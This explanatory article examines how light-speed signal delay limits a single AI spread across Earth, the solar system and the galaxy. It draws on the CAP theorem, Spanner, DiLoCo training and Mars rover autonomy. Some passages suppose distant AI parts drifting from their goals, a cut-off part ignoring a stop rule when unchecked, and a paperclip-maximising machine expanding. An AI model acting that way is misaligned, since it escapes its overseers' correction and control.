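# Signal delay and distance as limits on a single AI spread across planets and stars

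## What signal delay means for a single AI

Signal delay is the time a message takes to cross a distance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the delay between two places is at least the distance divided by that speed. Better equipment can bring the actual delay closer to this minimum. The delay is a fraction of a second on Earth, minutes or hours between planets, and years between stars.

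Some writers on the long-term future imagine a single AI in charge of a planet, a solar system or even a galaxy. Because signals take time to travel, parts of such an AI beyond some distance would have to act without waiting for instructions, and parts that act alone for long enough may come to pursue different goals. This matters to astronomers searching for extraterrestrial civilisations because many separate powers in a galaxy might leave different traces than a single power would. It matters to philosophers because it bears on whether any single authority could last. Nobody has built an AI of this size, so most of the reasoning is theoretical and draws on physics, experience with computer networks and spacecraft, and analogies with human colonies.

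### Delays and the delay ratio

Light moves more slowly in glass than in empty space. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021) uses a refractive index of 1.4675 for long-distance fibre, which cuts the speed of light to about 204,000 kilometres per second. A message to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, takes about 98 milliseconds in that fibre, against 67 in a vacuum. Real networks are slower. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) cites a rule of thumb from earlier measurements that multiplies the line-of-sight distance by 2.1, then divides by the speed of light in fibre. By that rule, the same message takes about a fifth of a second.

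Whether a delay matters depends on how quickly the system has to act. The delay ratio is the round-trip signal delay divided by the time the system takes to make a decision, or 2D/(vT) for a distance D, a signal speed v and a decision time T. When the ratio is well below 1, the centre can consult a distant part and hear back before the decision is due. When it is well above 1, the system must either delay the decision or make it without that part's input.

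The table gives the ratio for decision times of a tenth of a second and a year. A tenth of a second is roughly the cognitive response time of the human brain, which Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, attributes to the brain's size and the speed of its nerve signals. A year is the pace of a slow institution. The distances to the Moon, Neptune and Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, come from the Goethe-Institut. The width of the Milky Way comes from NASA's *What is a light-year?* and the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, from NASA's *How Does Webb See Back in Time?*. NASA gives a delay of four to 24 minutes for Mars, but the table uses 3.1 and 22.4 minutes, calculated from the distances NASA quotes (35 million and 250 million miles).

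| From Earth to | Distance | One-way delay | Delay ratio, 0.1-second decisions | Delay ratio, one-year decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth, vacuum | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | 1.3 | below 0.0001 |
| Far side of the Earth, fibre | 20,000 km | 98 milliseconds | 2 | below 0.0001 |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.28 seconds | 26 | below 0.0001 |
| Mars | 56 to 402 million km | 3.1 to 22.4 minutes | 3,800 to 27,000 | below 0.0001 |
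| Neptune | 4.5 billion km | about 4 hours | about 300,000 | 0.001 |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 light-years | 4.24 years | 2.7 billion | 8.5 |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 63 trillion | 200,000 |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 1,600 trillion | 5 million |

An AI that reviewed its plans once a year could keep Neptune informed between reviews, but not Proxima Centauri. If it reviewed them once a century, it could keep Proxima Centauri informed too, because the round-trip signal delay would be only 0.085 of the time between reviews. The far side of the galaxy would still be too far away.

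The ratio also rises when the machine thinks faster, so speeding up a computer has the same effect on the ratio as making it larger. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on minds that run far faster than human ones, uses an earlier, closely related measure, the ratio of communication delay to "thoughtspeed". For a mind sped up a millionfold, the essay puts that ratio at 10<sup>8</sup>, and a distant website would take a subjective day or two to answer.

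### Three senses of unity

People who speak of "a unified AI" may mean any of three things, and distance bears on each of them differently.

A single mind is a system whose parts exchange information fast enough to form one train of thought. According to Takahashi, the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how quickly it can respond as a whole. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting about hypothetical computers the size of a solar system or larger, suggests that delay may matter more than available power in determining whether such a machine works as one intelligence or as a "looser federation of sub-minds".

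In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

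In a mailing-list message of 22 November, written while he was still looking for a good definition of a singleton, Bostrom (1998) said that the term "does not imply a unity of mind". A singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones, including human minds. He saw the idea as having more to do with global efficiency, so he thought it incompatible with a wasteful race to colonise space of the kind that the economist Robin Hanson had modelled.

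Separate agents share a goal when they pursue the same end, whether or not they can communicate. Two copies of one program working around stars a thousand light-years apart would share a goal as long as neither changed, but they could not hold a conversation or stop each other from doing anything.

Each kind of unity can exist without the other two. An AI inside one building may be a single mind and rule nothing. Bostrom's world republic is a singleton whose citizens may disagree about nearly everything. However, he uses "agency" so broadly that his definition blurs the line between shared values and a singleton. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, he would count those values and everyone who held them as one agency, and therefore as a singleton. This kind of unity is attractive for distant colonies because they need no messages to maintain an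 existing agreement. But colonies that merely agree cannot stop a member that ceases to agree, so they lack the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton explicitly takes distance into account. He allows that many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were out of causal contact, meaning too far apart to affect one another. But he says a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. A colony would therefore end a singleton on Earth only if it were close enough to affect Earth and independent enough to refuse its orders.

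### The argument from distance to fragmentation

The argument that a large AI would break up has six steps. The steps come from different writers, often writing about human colonies or alien civilisations rather than AI.

1. Signals between distant parts are slow, and no technology can bring the delay below the travel time of light.
2. Some local events need an answer sooner than a message can travel to the centre and back.
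3. The local parts must therefore decide for themselves.
4. Parts that decide for themselves also learn from what happens to them, and change.
5. The centre hears of each change late, and its correction arrives later still.
6. The parts therefore diverge from the centre and from one another.

Slow signals (step 1) are a problem only for the single mind, because they slow it down. A system spread over light-hours could still have one train of thought if it thought no faster than its longest link allowed. The whole argument at this step depends on the light-speed limit. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), which sets out the reasoning behind a search for the waste heat of alien civilisations, accepts that a highly organised species could impose one culture on a whole galaxy if it could communicate arbitrarily fast.

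Urgent local events (step 2) make it risky to wait for a distant reply. A crew on Mars faces a delay of up to 20 minutes each way, and NASA concludes that its astronauts must be able to deal with equipment failures and medical emergencies with minimal support from Earth. By the time advice arrived, the emergency might be over. Step 2 requires only that some events be this urgent. An AI could wait years for the centre's view on where to build next, but it could lose a power plant if it didn't respond to a fire within seconds.

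In local decision (step 3), the system delegates a choice to a distant part because consulting the centre would take too long. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that spacecraft need a high degree of autonomy because of the distances between stars. For the delegated decisions, at least, the system is no longer a single mind. The other two kinds of unity remain, much as a ship's captain who settles a matter at sea still works for the owners. But the centre's control now depends on the distant part's loyalty.

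To soften this step, Takahashi considers whether an agent could station copies of itself in distant places beforehand and communicate with them based on predictions of how the situation there would change. He then points to known limits on systems of copies. Under Brewer's CAP theorem, when a computer network splits and its copies lose contact, a copy can answer at once from information that may be out of date or refuse to answer until contact returns, but it cannot guarantee an answer that is both prompt and consistent with the other copies. A related theorem shows that one failed process can prevent the rest from reaching agreement in any guaranteed time. Takahashi notes that in many practical cases a system avoids these difficulties by waiting for the failure to clear, but urgent events leave no time to wait.

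Step 4, in which the parts learn and change, is the first to put the shared goal at risk. It is an assumption about how the parts work rather than a consequence of the physics, though it is somewhat plausible. An interstellar probe might have to design and build infrastructure from local materials in conditions its makers never saw, and a machine that could not learn would do that badly. But a machine could learn to smelt an unfamiliar ore without coming to pursue a different goal. The argument works only if the changes eventually reach the goals too. Curtis and colleagues describe a mild version of this process in their hypothetical giant computers, whose distant regions would develop different solutions under different local conditions. They count this as an advantage because the variety helps the whole machine adapt.

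Late correction (step 5) threatens the singleton, since both of Bostrom's powers depend on acting in time. The relevant comparison is between the round-trip time and the time the parts take to change. This differs from the delay ratio, because a system might make decisions in a second while its goals shift only over centuries. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* makes this comparison for societies. It argues that the coordination needed for a single culture becomes impossible once light takes much longer to travel between colonies than cultures take to evolve, or even once it takes a substantial fraction of a lifetime. Its historical parallel is the European empires, whose slow communications let distinct cultures develop in the colonies, and which in some cases controlled those colonies only through costly military force.

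Torres makes the same point about government in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). A police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery is of little use, and the delays in space are far longer. The planet Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light-years away. A ship that left in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive in about 2098, and news of its safe arrival would reach Earth in 2118. A government on Earth would learn of a decision by the colonists two decades late, and an order reversing it would take two more decades to arrive.

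All three kinds of unity fail together at divergence (step 6), leaving separate agents with a common ancestor. The 2014 paper calls the human or alien version a "supercivilization", meaning many widely separated civilisations whose shared features come from their common origin rather than from coordination.

Getting from divergence to war takes a further argument. Torres's is that colonies that no longer understand or trust each other will arm, and no government will be near enough to restrain them. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that reconstructs Torres's reasoning premise by premise, lists "distance and communication breakdown" as one of three reasons why no common authority could form, along with the splitting of humanity into new species and the power of future weapons. The post doubts the final step to war, because isolated colonies with no shared resources have little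 to fight over. Someone could accept all six steps and agree with either Torres or the post.

### Drift and selection

Parts of a single AI can diverge through value drift or selection. Value drift is an unintended change over time in what an agent or institution pursues. Selection is the spread of variants that expand or copy themselves faster, regardless of what their makers wanted.

A single agent's goals can drift even if it has no rivals or offspring. A solitary probe might end up with a different goal because of damage to its memory or an unlucky lesson from experience. Nothing fixes the direction of such changes, so two parts of an AI that drift will probably end up with different goals. A colony may also change itself deliberately. Torres expects people in space to alter their bodies and brains with technology, and thinks this is more likely than natural selection to shape what they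 become. For the centre, such a change is still drift, because nobody there intended it.

Selection needs a population. According to Torres, its members must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some must reproduce more than others. No individual has to change. Suppose that 1,000 probes can each build copies of themselves from local material, and that a small difference in one probe's instructions makes it copy itself twice as often as the rest. The ordinary probes double in number every 1,000 years, and the variant's line doubles every 500. After 10,000 years the ordinary probes have doubled ten times and the variants twenty, so there are about a million of each. The variant trait has spread from one probe in a thousand to half of them, though every probe has kept the goal it started with. In general, if ordinary probes double in number every T years and variants every T′ years, the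 ratio of variants to ordinary probes grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/T′ − t/T</sup> over t years. This calculation ignores limits on material and room, which any real expansion would meet.

Unlike drift, selection consistently favours whatever spreads, which may have little to do with what the makers valued. A safeguard against drift may not prevent selection, and vice versa. Perfect memory would stop goals from changing inside each probe, but the faster line in the example would still overtake the slower. A ban on copying would stop selection, but a lone probe could still drift. Bostrom saw the control of selection as one of the main reasons to want a singleton, which could prevent harmful evolution by changing which variants prosper. He thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. Signal delay complicates such control, because a centre that learns of a fast-copying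 variant decades after it appears has to deal with all the descendants the variant has produced since.

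## One AI spread across the Earth

A message can travel through fibre to the far side of the Earth and back in about 200 milliseconds, so the parts of an AI that thinks at human speed could stay in conversation across the planet. In his 2011 essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell argued that the parts of a much faster AI could not, and would grow into separate cultures even on one planet.

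### Cannell's argument from speed

To a mind that runs S times faster than a human one, a delay of t seconds lasts S × t subjective seconds. At a million times human speed, a 200-millisecond round trip lasts 200,000 subjective seconds, or about 2.3 days. Cannell got the figure of a million by assuming that circuits modelled on the brain could produce a thought in about a thousand clock cycles and run at billions of cycles per second. He thought a speed-up of a billion might follow if a 100-gigahertz chip could produce a second's worth of thought in 100 cycles, but no commercial processor has since come close to that clock rate.

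The table does the same multiplication for three distances, assuming straight fibre. Real cable routes roughly double the waits.

| Distance | Round trip | Wait at a million times human speed | Wait at a billion times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 9.8 milliseconds | 2.7 hours | 113 days |
| 20,000 km | 196 milliseconds | 2.3 days | 6.2 years |

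Cannell compared these waits with human history by dividing the delay by a unit of thought of about a millisecond, roughly the shortest interval between a neuron's signals. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the ratio was above 10<sup>9</sup>. New ideas and small changes in belief arose within each group far faster than they could reach other groups, so dialects became languages, as when the Indo-European languages diverged from one ancestor over five or six thousand years, and groups became separate cultures. The ratio is now about 10<sup>2</sup>, and he thought ideas spread quickly enough for cultures to have begun converging. Thinking a million times faster would raise the ratio to 10<sup>8</sup>, which he matched with the Roman Empire and the United States before the Civil War, and thinking a billion times faster would raise it to 10<sup>11</sup>, which he matched with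 prehistory. He concluded that strong singletons, and even world governments and modern markets, would be unlikely or impossible at such speeds.

The comparison with Rome is weaker evidence against a singleton than this conclusion suggests. At a millionfold speed-up, the ratio of 10<sup>8</sup> corresponds to a human delay of about 28 hours. Roman couriers took much longer than that to reach the provinces, yet Rome governed them for centuries. On Cannell's own scale, then, a millionfold speed-up would allow local cultures to differ under one government. A billionfold speed-up is a harder case, because its ratio of 10<sup>11</sup> corresponds to a human delay of about three years.

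Using the ratio also assumes that everything that matters speeds up along with thought, but physical work would not. Cannell himself noted that even if nanotechnology cut the time needed to replace a whole generation of computer hardware to eight hours, a mind running at a billion times human speed would wait nearly a million subjective years. In those eight hours, parts of an AI on opposite sides of the Earth could exchange 144,000 rounds of messages, so they would have ample time to consult each other about anything they had to build.

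Cannell considered the capacity of the cables as well as the delay. If a mind takes up 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, copying it across the Atlantic at the full eight terabits per second he gave for the cables of 2011 would take 100 seconds. That is about three years to a mind running at a million times human speed and about 3,200 years at a billion times. Cannell's own figures, ten seconds and hundreds of thousands of subjective years, do not follow from his inputs. Laying more cable would shorten the transfer but not the signal delay.

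### Waiting, expansion and electronic markets

Readers raised several objections in the essay's comments. One argued that an AI whose goals require it to talk to the rest of the world can wait as long as it takes, because a machine need not share human impatience. The same reader added that even a copy of a human mind need not run at full speed all the time.

This answers Cannell only if the parts stop changing while they wait. A part that pauses for 2.3 subjective days has no new thoughts that could separate it from the others, but one that keeps thinking about the question may reach a conclusion before the reply arrives. An AI can therefore stay unified by waiting, but it gives up much of the advantage of its speed and could lose to a rival that does not wait.

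Commenters also objected to Cannell's conclusion that fast civilisations would turn inward. He reasoned that each gain in speed makes a voyage to the stars subjectively longer, and so makes investment in better computers more attractive by comparison. Commenters replied that this would not affect an AI with expansionist goals. A machine whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips has no reason to care how long a voyage feels. They argued that a single such machine would be enough to start an expansion, and that it would probably win any competition for resources with inward-looking civilisations. One commenter accepted that isolated cultures would diverge, and thought that a world with many of them was therefore especially likely to produce an exception.

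Another reader suggested that a machine's patience should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, not on how fast it thinks. Cannell tended to agree. He answered that faster thought lowers the subjective return on computer hardware as much as it lowers the return on space travel, so impatience was not his main argument.

One reader commented that trading programs in electronic markets already decide so quickly that they cannot usefully consult equally fast programs more than a few kilometres away, because conditions at one machine change before a signal can reach the other. The comment included no measurements, but a round trip through fibre to a machine five kilometres away takes about 49 microseconds, so a program that must respond within 20 microseconds has to use the data it already has. The reader added that it was becoming more efficient to repeat a computation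 locally than to send its result. Cannell agreed, and compared this with a fast mind keeping its own copy of much of the internet.

A firm that trades in several cities has to let the program in each city act on local prices within microseconds. This does not make the programs rivals, because the firm sets their limits in advance and can check their positions many times a day.

### What copies can agree on when a link fails

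Waiting helps only if messages eventually arrive. The CAP theorem, which Takahashi cites for the case in which they do not, began in 2000 as a conjecture by the computer scientist Eric Brewer that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network failures all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, gave these terms exact definitions and proved the conjecture:

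- Consistency means that the system behaves as if it had one copy of the data and handled requests one at a time. Anyone who reads a value after a change is complete gets the changed value or a later one.
- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages, including all messages between two groups of machines.

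The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a system has all three properties, and divide its machines into two groups that cannot reach each other. A client changes a value from "old" to "new" in one group. Availability requires that group to complete the change without hearing from the other. Another client then requests the value from the second group, which must also respond. That group has received no message about the change, so it answers "old". The change was already complete, so the answer violates consistency.

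Suppose the value is an instruction to an AI with halves in London and Sydney. Someone in London changes the instruction from "continue" to "stop" while the cables are down. The Sydney half can act on the outdated "continue" or do nothing until contact returns. Greater intelligence would not help, because the new instruction has not reached Sydney.

Gilbert and Lynch also examined whether clocks help. A machine without a clock cannot tell a lost message from a late one, so a system that always responds cannot guarantee consistency even when every message gets through. If each machine has a clock and knows the longest time a message can take, it can wait for one round trip plus processing time and then conclude that a message was lost. The system must still choose between responding and staying consistent during a failure, but it can limit inconsistency to those times.

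They also defined a weaker guarantee that limits how long the inconsistency lasts. A central machine numbers every change, sends it to all the others and keeps resending it until each has confirmed. During a failure, some machines may return old values. Once messages have flowed without loss for longer than a fixed time t, every later reading reflects the changes made before that period. A cut cable would therefore divide the AI only for the length of the cut plus t, though nobody could undo what the machines in Sydney had done in the meantime.

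Brewer wrote in *CAP Twelve Years Later* that the popular summary of his idea, that a designer can have only two of three properties, "was always misleading" because it oversimplified the tensions among them. Designers who plan explicitly for network failures can get some of all three.

The CAP theorem's definition of availability sets no time limit, so a system with unbroken links can be both consistent and available despite long delays, if its users accept the wait. But when a part of the system must decide before a reply could reach it, a working link is no more useful for that decision than a broken one.

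### The price of agreement in a global database

Spanner, a database Google built to hold data in many parts of the world, shows how long agreement between distant computers can take in practice. Each piece of data has copies in several data centres. One copy acts as leader, and a change takes effect only when a majority of the copies has accepted it (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, *Spanner*, 2012). Each change therefore takes at least 10 milliseconds if the nearest majority is 1,000 kilometres away, and at least 200 milliseconds if it is on the other side of the world.

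Spanner also guarantees that if one change finishes before another starts, it gets the earlier timestamp, even if the two happen on different continents. This is difficult because no two clocks agree perfectly. Google's machines compare their clocks with GPS receivers and atomic clocks every 30 seconds, and assume that their own clocks may drift by up to 200 microseconds per second. This allowance adds up to six milliseconds of uncertainty before the next comparison. Total uncertainty varies between about one and seven milliseconds and is usually around four. Before completing a change, the leader waits until the timestamp has definitely passed. To a mind running at a million times human speed, four milliseconds would feel like 67 minutes.

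Google's advertising system, Spanner's first customer, kept five copies of its data spread across the United States. Corbett and colleagues expected most other applications to keep three to five copies within one region, giving up some protection against disasters for faster responses.

When a network failure does split the copies, Spanner gives up availability, so the side with a majority carries on and the other side can make no changes. Such splits are rare because Google runs Spanner on its own private network and typically connects each data centre with at least three independent fibres. As of 2017, network problems accounted for fewer than 8% of Spanner's internal incidents, and the database was available more than 99.999% of the time.

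Some operations need no waiting. Spanner keeps old versions of its data, so users can read past data from any copy, up to the time through which that copy is known to be complete. Operators can also schedule a change to the database's structure, and every copy switches at the chosen time. An AI built the same way could have one memory of everything except the most recent fraction of a second, and could adopt a new plan everywhere at once if its parts had agreed on the time beforehand.

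### Training one model at several sites

Copies of a learning system can differ by degrees because each changes with what it learns, whereas copies of a database entry either match or don't. In the argument that distance leads to fragmentation, this divergence is what puts a shared goal at risk. Engineers who train one AI model at several sites let its copies diverge slightly, then reverse the divergence.

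A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to improve the model's predictions. In conventional training, many groups of chips hold the same parameters, and each group computes an adjustment from its own share of the data. The groups pool their adjustments before any of them takes the next step, so one slow machine or connection can hold up all the others.

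In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets the groups work apart for longer. Each of M sites starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone on different data for H steps. It then reports the difference between its old and new parameters. The system averages these differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

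Here θ<sub>old</sub> is the model that all the sites started from and θ<sub>m</sub> is the copy at site m. The system scales this average, adds some momentum from earlier rounds, and subtracts the result from the old model, so that the model moves the way the copies moved on average. Every site then resumes from the new model. The sites communicate once every H steps, so the total traffic falls by a factor of H. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, merges fragments of the model at different times to avoid a burst of traffic at each merge. The sites also keep training while a merge is in transit, with little loss of quality if the overlap is short.

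Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement and describes the choice in terms of the CAP theorem. Consistency means that every chip has the same parameters, and availability means that training continues when hardware fails. Conventional training puts consistency first, while the new method puts availability first. A central program merges whatever the sites have sent once a minimum number have reported, and a site that was briefly out of contact catches up later. In most of the experiments, the program merged each of the model's 24 fragments once every 24 steps.

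The copies move apart considerably between merges. The team found that the changes at different sites were "almost pairwise orthogonal", or nearly at right angles to each other. Two copies that each move a distance R at right angles end up 1.4R apart, farther from each other than from where they started. Averaging such changes mostly cancels them. With M sites, the average has a length of only R/√M, or 0.35R for eight sites. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, so the merged change kept its full length. For a small model trained at 16 sites, this raised the average score on tests with images from 28.2 to 33.6.

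Averaging the copies' changes produces a good model even though the changes are nearly unrelated, probably because each one contains a small improvement common to all the copies, which are learning the same task. A larger part of each change depends on the data that copy happened to see. Averaging preserves the common part and shrinks the rest.

In the team's main comparison, a model with five billion parameters trained at eight simulated sites scored about as well as one trained conventionally, averaging 69.8 against 70.1 on text tests and 58.8 against 58.7 on image tests. The team also simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and the two systems' models had similar scores. After identical further training, the decoupled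 model scored higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). In smaller models, going from eight sites to 16 reduced quality slightly.

Other results are less favourable. Acker and colleagues (2025), whose findings the Google team discusses, trained a model with their own version of DiLoCo and found it worse than conventional training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies a basic trade-off in which more steps between merges make the copies diverge further, so their average becomes a poorer guide to what closely synchronised training would have done. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives up exact agreement even at the merges and lets the copies remain slightly different, provided that the disagreement stays low. Training progressed about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo and coped better with communication failures.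 Allowing more disagreement reduced the chips' idle time but made training less stable.

To test its method at real distances, the Google team trained a model with 12 billion parameters at eight sites across the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did in one data centre, while conventional training across the same sites was more than ten to 20 times slower. The team called the comparison somewhat contrived, because a large project would reserve network capacity in advance. Data volume was the main obstacle. Signal delay would probably not prevent the method from working across oceans, because each exchange has two training steps to finish, and a step took one or five seconds in the team's simulations, far longer than a 200-millisecond round trip.

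These experiments measured test scores and the distances between the copies' parameters, but did not examine goals. The copies also learned the same task from shares of the same data. Parts of an AI working in Lagos and Tokyo would learn from different events, and their changes would probably be harder to merge.

### Which kinds of unity survive on one planet

Whether an AI spread across the Earth could be a single mind depends on how fast it thinks. At human speed, it could deliberate as a whole and leave only its quickest reactions to local parts. At a million times human speed, its parts could still share a train of thought if each step took several subjective days. Otherwise, they would be separate minds exchanging messages. The builders could avoid this by keeping the whole machine in one building.

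A singleton is more durable, because its authority only needs to act faster than events in the world, and most of those are slow. A centre that learns of a new factory or an advancing army within 200 milliseconds can respond long before either is a threat. It is more vulnerable to severed cables and to attacks that run entirely in software, which could finish before an order arrived. The builders have to decide in advance whether a part that is cut off should stop or continue on its last instructions. If it stops, as the minority side of a Spanner database does, the centre keeps control but can't use that part until the cable is repaired. Stopping protects the centre's control only if the part obeys the rule when nobody can check.

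A shared goal is the easiest of the three to preserve on Earth. If distant copies report their state continuously, a correction from the centre can reach any copy about 200 milliseconds after that copy changes. The correction would overwrite the change, much as a site in Decoupled DiLoCo replaces its own parameters when a merged fragment arrives. At a million times human speed, a copy would have only days of subjective time to drift before a correction arrived. At a billion times human speed, it would have about six years, long enough for a person's aims to change, and Cannell's argument is strongest at this speed. Such an AI could still preserve its goal by pausing its distant parts, but it would lose most of its speed.

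## Mars rovers and distant spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers already let distant machines make some decisions because waiting for instructions from Earth would take too long. Mars rovers are the best-documented example. Over almost three decades, engineers have given the rovers more of the decisions that cannot wait and kept most of the others on Earth.

### Why nobody steers a rover live

A signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars at their average distance, which makes live steering impossible, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The laboratory, in California, runs the rovers for NASA.

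Suppose a driver on Earth sees a rock in a picture from the rover and sends a command to turn. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, the command arrives 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. On its longest one-day drive, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres in about four hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that pace it would travel 62 metres before the command arrived, and could hit the rock on the way. A cautious driver could move the rover one metre at a time and wait for a new picture after each move, but the rover would then cover only 12 metres in eight hours.

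A spacecraft cannot pause its landing to wait for instructions from Earth. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere, and its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when engineers learned that its descent had begun.

### How Earth and the rover divide a day

In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied how a team operates Curiosity, an older rover. The team plans at three levels. Strategic plans cover weeks or months and set large objectives, such as reaching a particular rock formation. "Supratactical" plans cover about a week and divide energy, time and data among the instruments. Tactical plans contain the commands for the next Martian day (sol), or for several sols over a weekend. People on Earth do all three kinds of planning, so the rover makes only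 smaller decisions, such as how to get around a rock.

The team usually sends commands in the Martian morning. The rover carries them out and returns data three to five times during the sol through spacecraft orbiting Mars. The team can base its next plan only on data that has reached Earth before the planning shift, so engineers schedule the most important pictures before the last transmission that will arrive in time. They also avoid driving away afterwards, since scientists may want a closer look at something in those pictures.

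A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the time of day on Mars shifts relative to the time on Earth. On some days the data arrives too late for a planning shift in normal working hours. The team then limits what the rover may do until the next plan is ready. Staff told Gaines and colleagues that these restricted sols were a significant obstacle when the rover was driving.

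Signal delay is only a small part of the daily planning cycle. For the earlier Spirit and Opportunity rovers, *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* (2007) gives a planning turnaround of 18 hours or less. A signal's longest round trip to Mars takes about 45 minutes, or 4% of 18 hours. Human planning, sleep and relay spacecraft timing cause most of the wait, so rovers need more autonomy than the speed of light alone would require. The same work separated tasks that had to follow the Martian clock from long-term planning, which could go more slowly without loss.

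### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA first put AI software in primary command of a spacecraft on 17 May 1999, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. The spacecraft, Deep Space 1, was nearly 120 million kilometres away, a round trip of about 13 minutes. The software, called Remote Agent, had three parts:

- The Planner turned general goals from Earth into detailed activities. One such goal was "Find your position, and fire your ion engine whenever practical."
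- The Executive turned the plan into commands for the spacecraft.
- Livingstone monitored the equipment and diagnosed faults.

If the camera stopped responding, for example, the Executive would first switch it off and on again. If that failed, the Planner would make a new plan that still met the goals without the camera. If the problem was too serious to plan around, the program would stop and wait for help from Earth.

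Engineers tested Remote Agent with four simulated failures, described in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). When the camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use. It restarted an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device the sensor was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed stuck off.

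A real fault appeared less than 24 hours into the test, when Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. Engineers paused the experiment and traced the fault to a timing error in an exchange between two parts of the program. They had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the error. They judged it safe to continue without a repair, and Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for six more hours on 21 May, meeting the last of the experiment's objectives. The program had behaved in a way its makers had not foreseen, even though its goals had not changed.

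### Self-driving and automatic choice of targets

The Opportunity rover's software assessed the terrain for at most 2.4 kilometres of driving in 14 years. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) reported in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that Perseverance's software assessed the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover travelled in its first Martian year. Its navigation system, AutoNav, maps the ground ahead with pairs of cameras, then calculates a path around rocks and steep slopes to a destination chosen on Earth. AutoNav does not recognise sand, so human planners mark sandy areas on the rover's map as zones to avoid, according to NASA.

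Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the autonomous share at over 90%, but its breakdown attributes 75% to driving in which the software steers around obstacles and 23% to driving that directly follows a path sent from Earth. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the 90% as distance that AutoNav helped to "execute or evaluate", so that figure probably includes stretches where the software examined the ground while the rover followed a route planned by humans.

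Until 2026, the main limit on how far Perseverance could drive was its uncertainty about its own position. Small errors in measuring its movement could add up to 35 metres on a long drive, and the rover might then stop early to avoid possible hazards nearby. Specialists on Earth would match its pictures to images from orbit and send back its location, which could take a day or more. On 2 February 2026, Perseverance made this comparison itself for the first time in regular operations. The calculation takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). JPL says the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth. However, it can locate itself only within a map that engineers have sent, and the first such map for this region covered about a square kilometre.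 As of 16 February, its longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres over three sols.

Engineers have also let rovers make some scientific choices. A program called AEGIS, in use on Opportunity from 2010 and on Curiosity from 2016, searches a rover's pictures for rocks that match criteria set by scientists, then aims an instrument at the best match. This lets the rover examine something at a new location before anyone on Earth has seen it. For Perseverance, JPL planned to introduce an onboard scheduler in stages. The first stage lets activities start early or late, or take more or less time, but keeps their order. The second adds extra activities when the rover can accommodate them. Gaines and colleagues report that Curiosity staff had suggested something similar, because plans include spare time that often goes unused.

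### The drives planned by a language model

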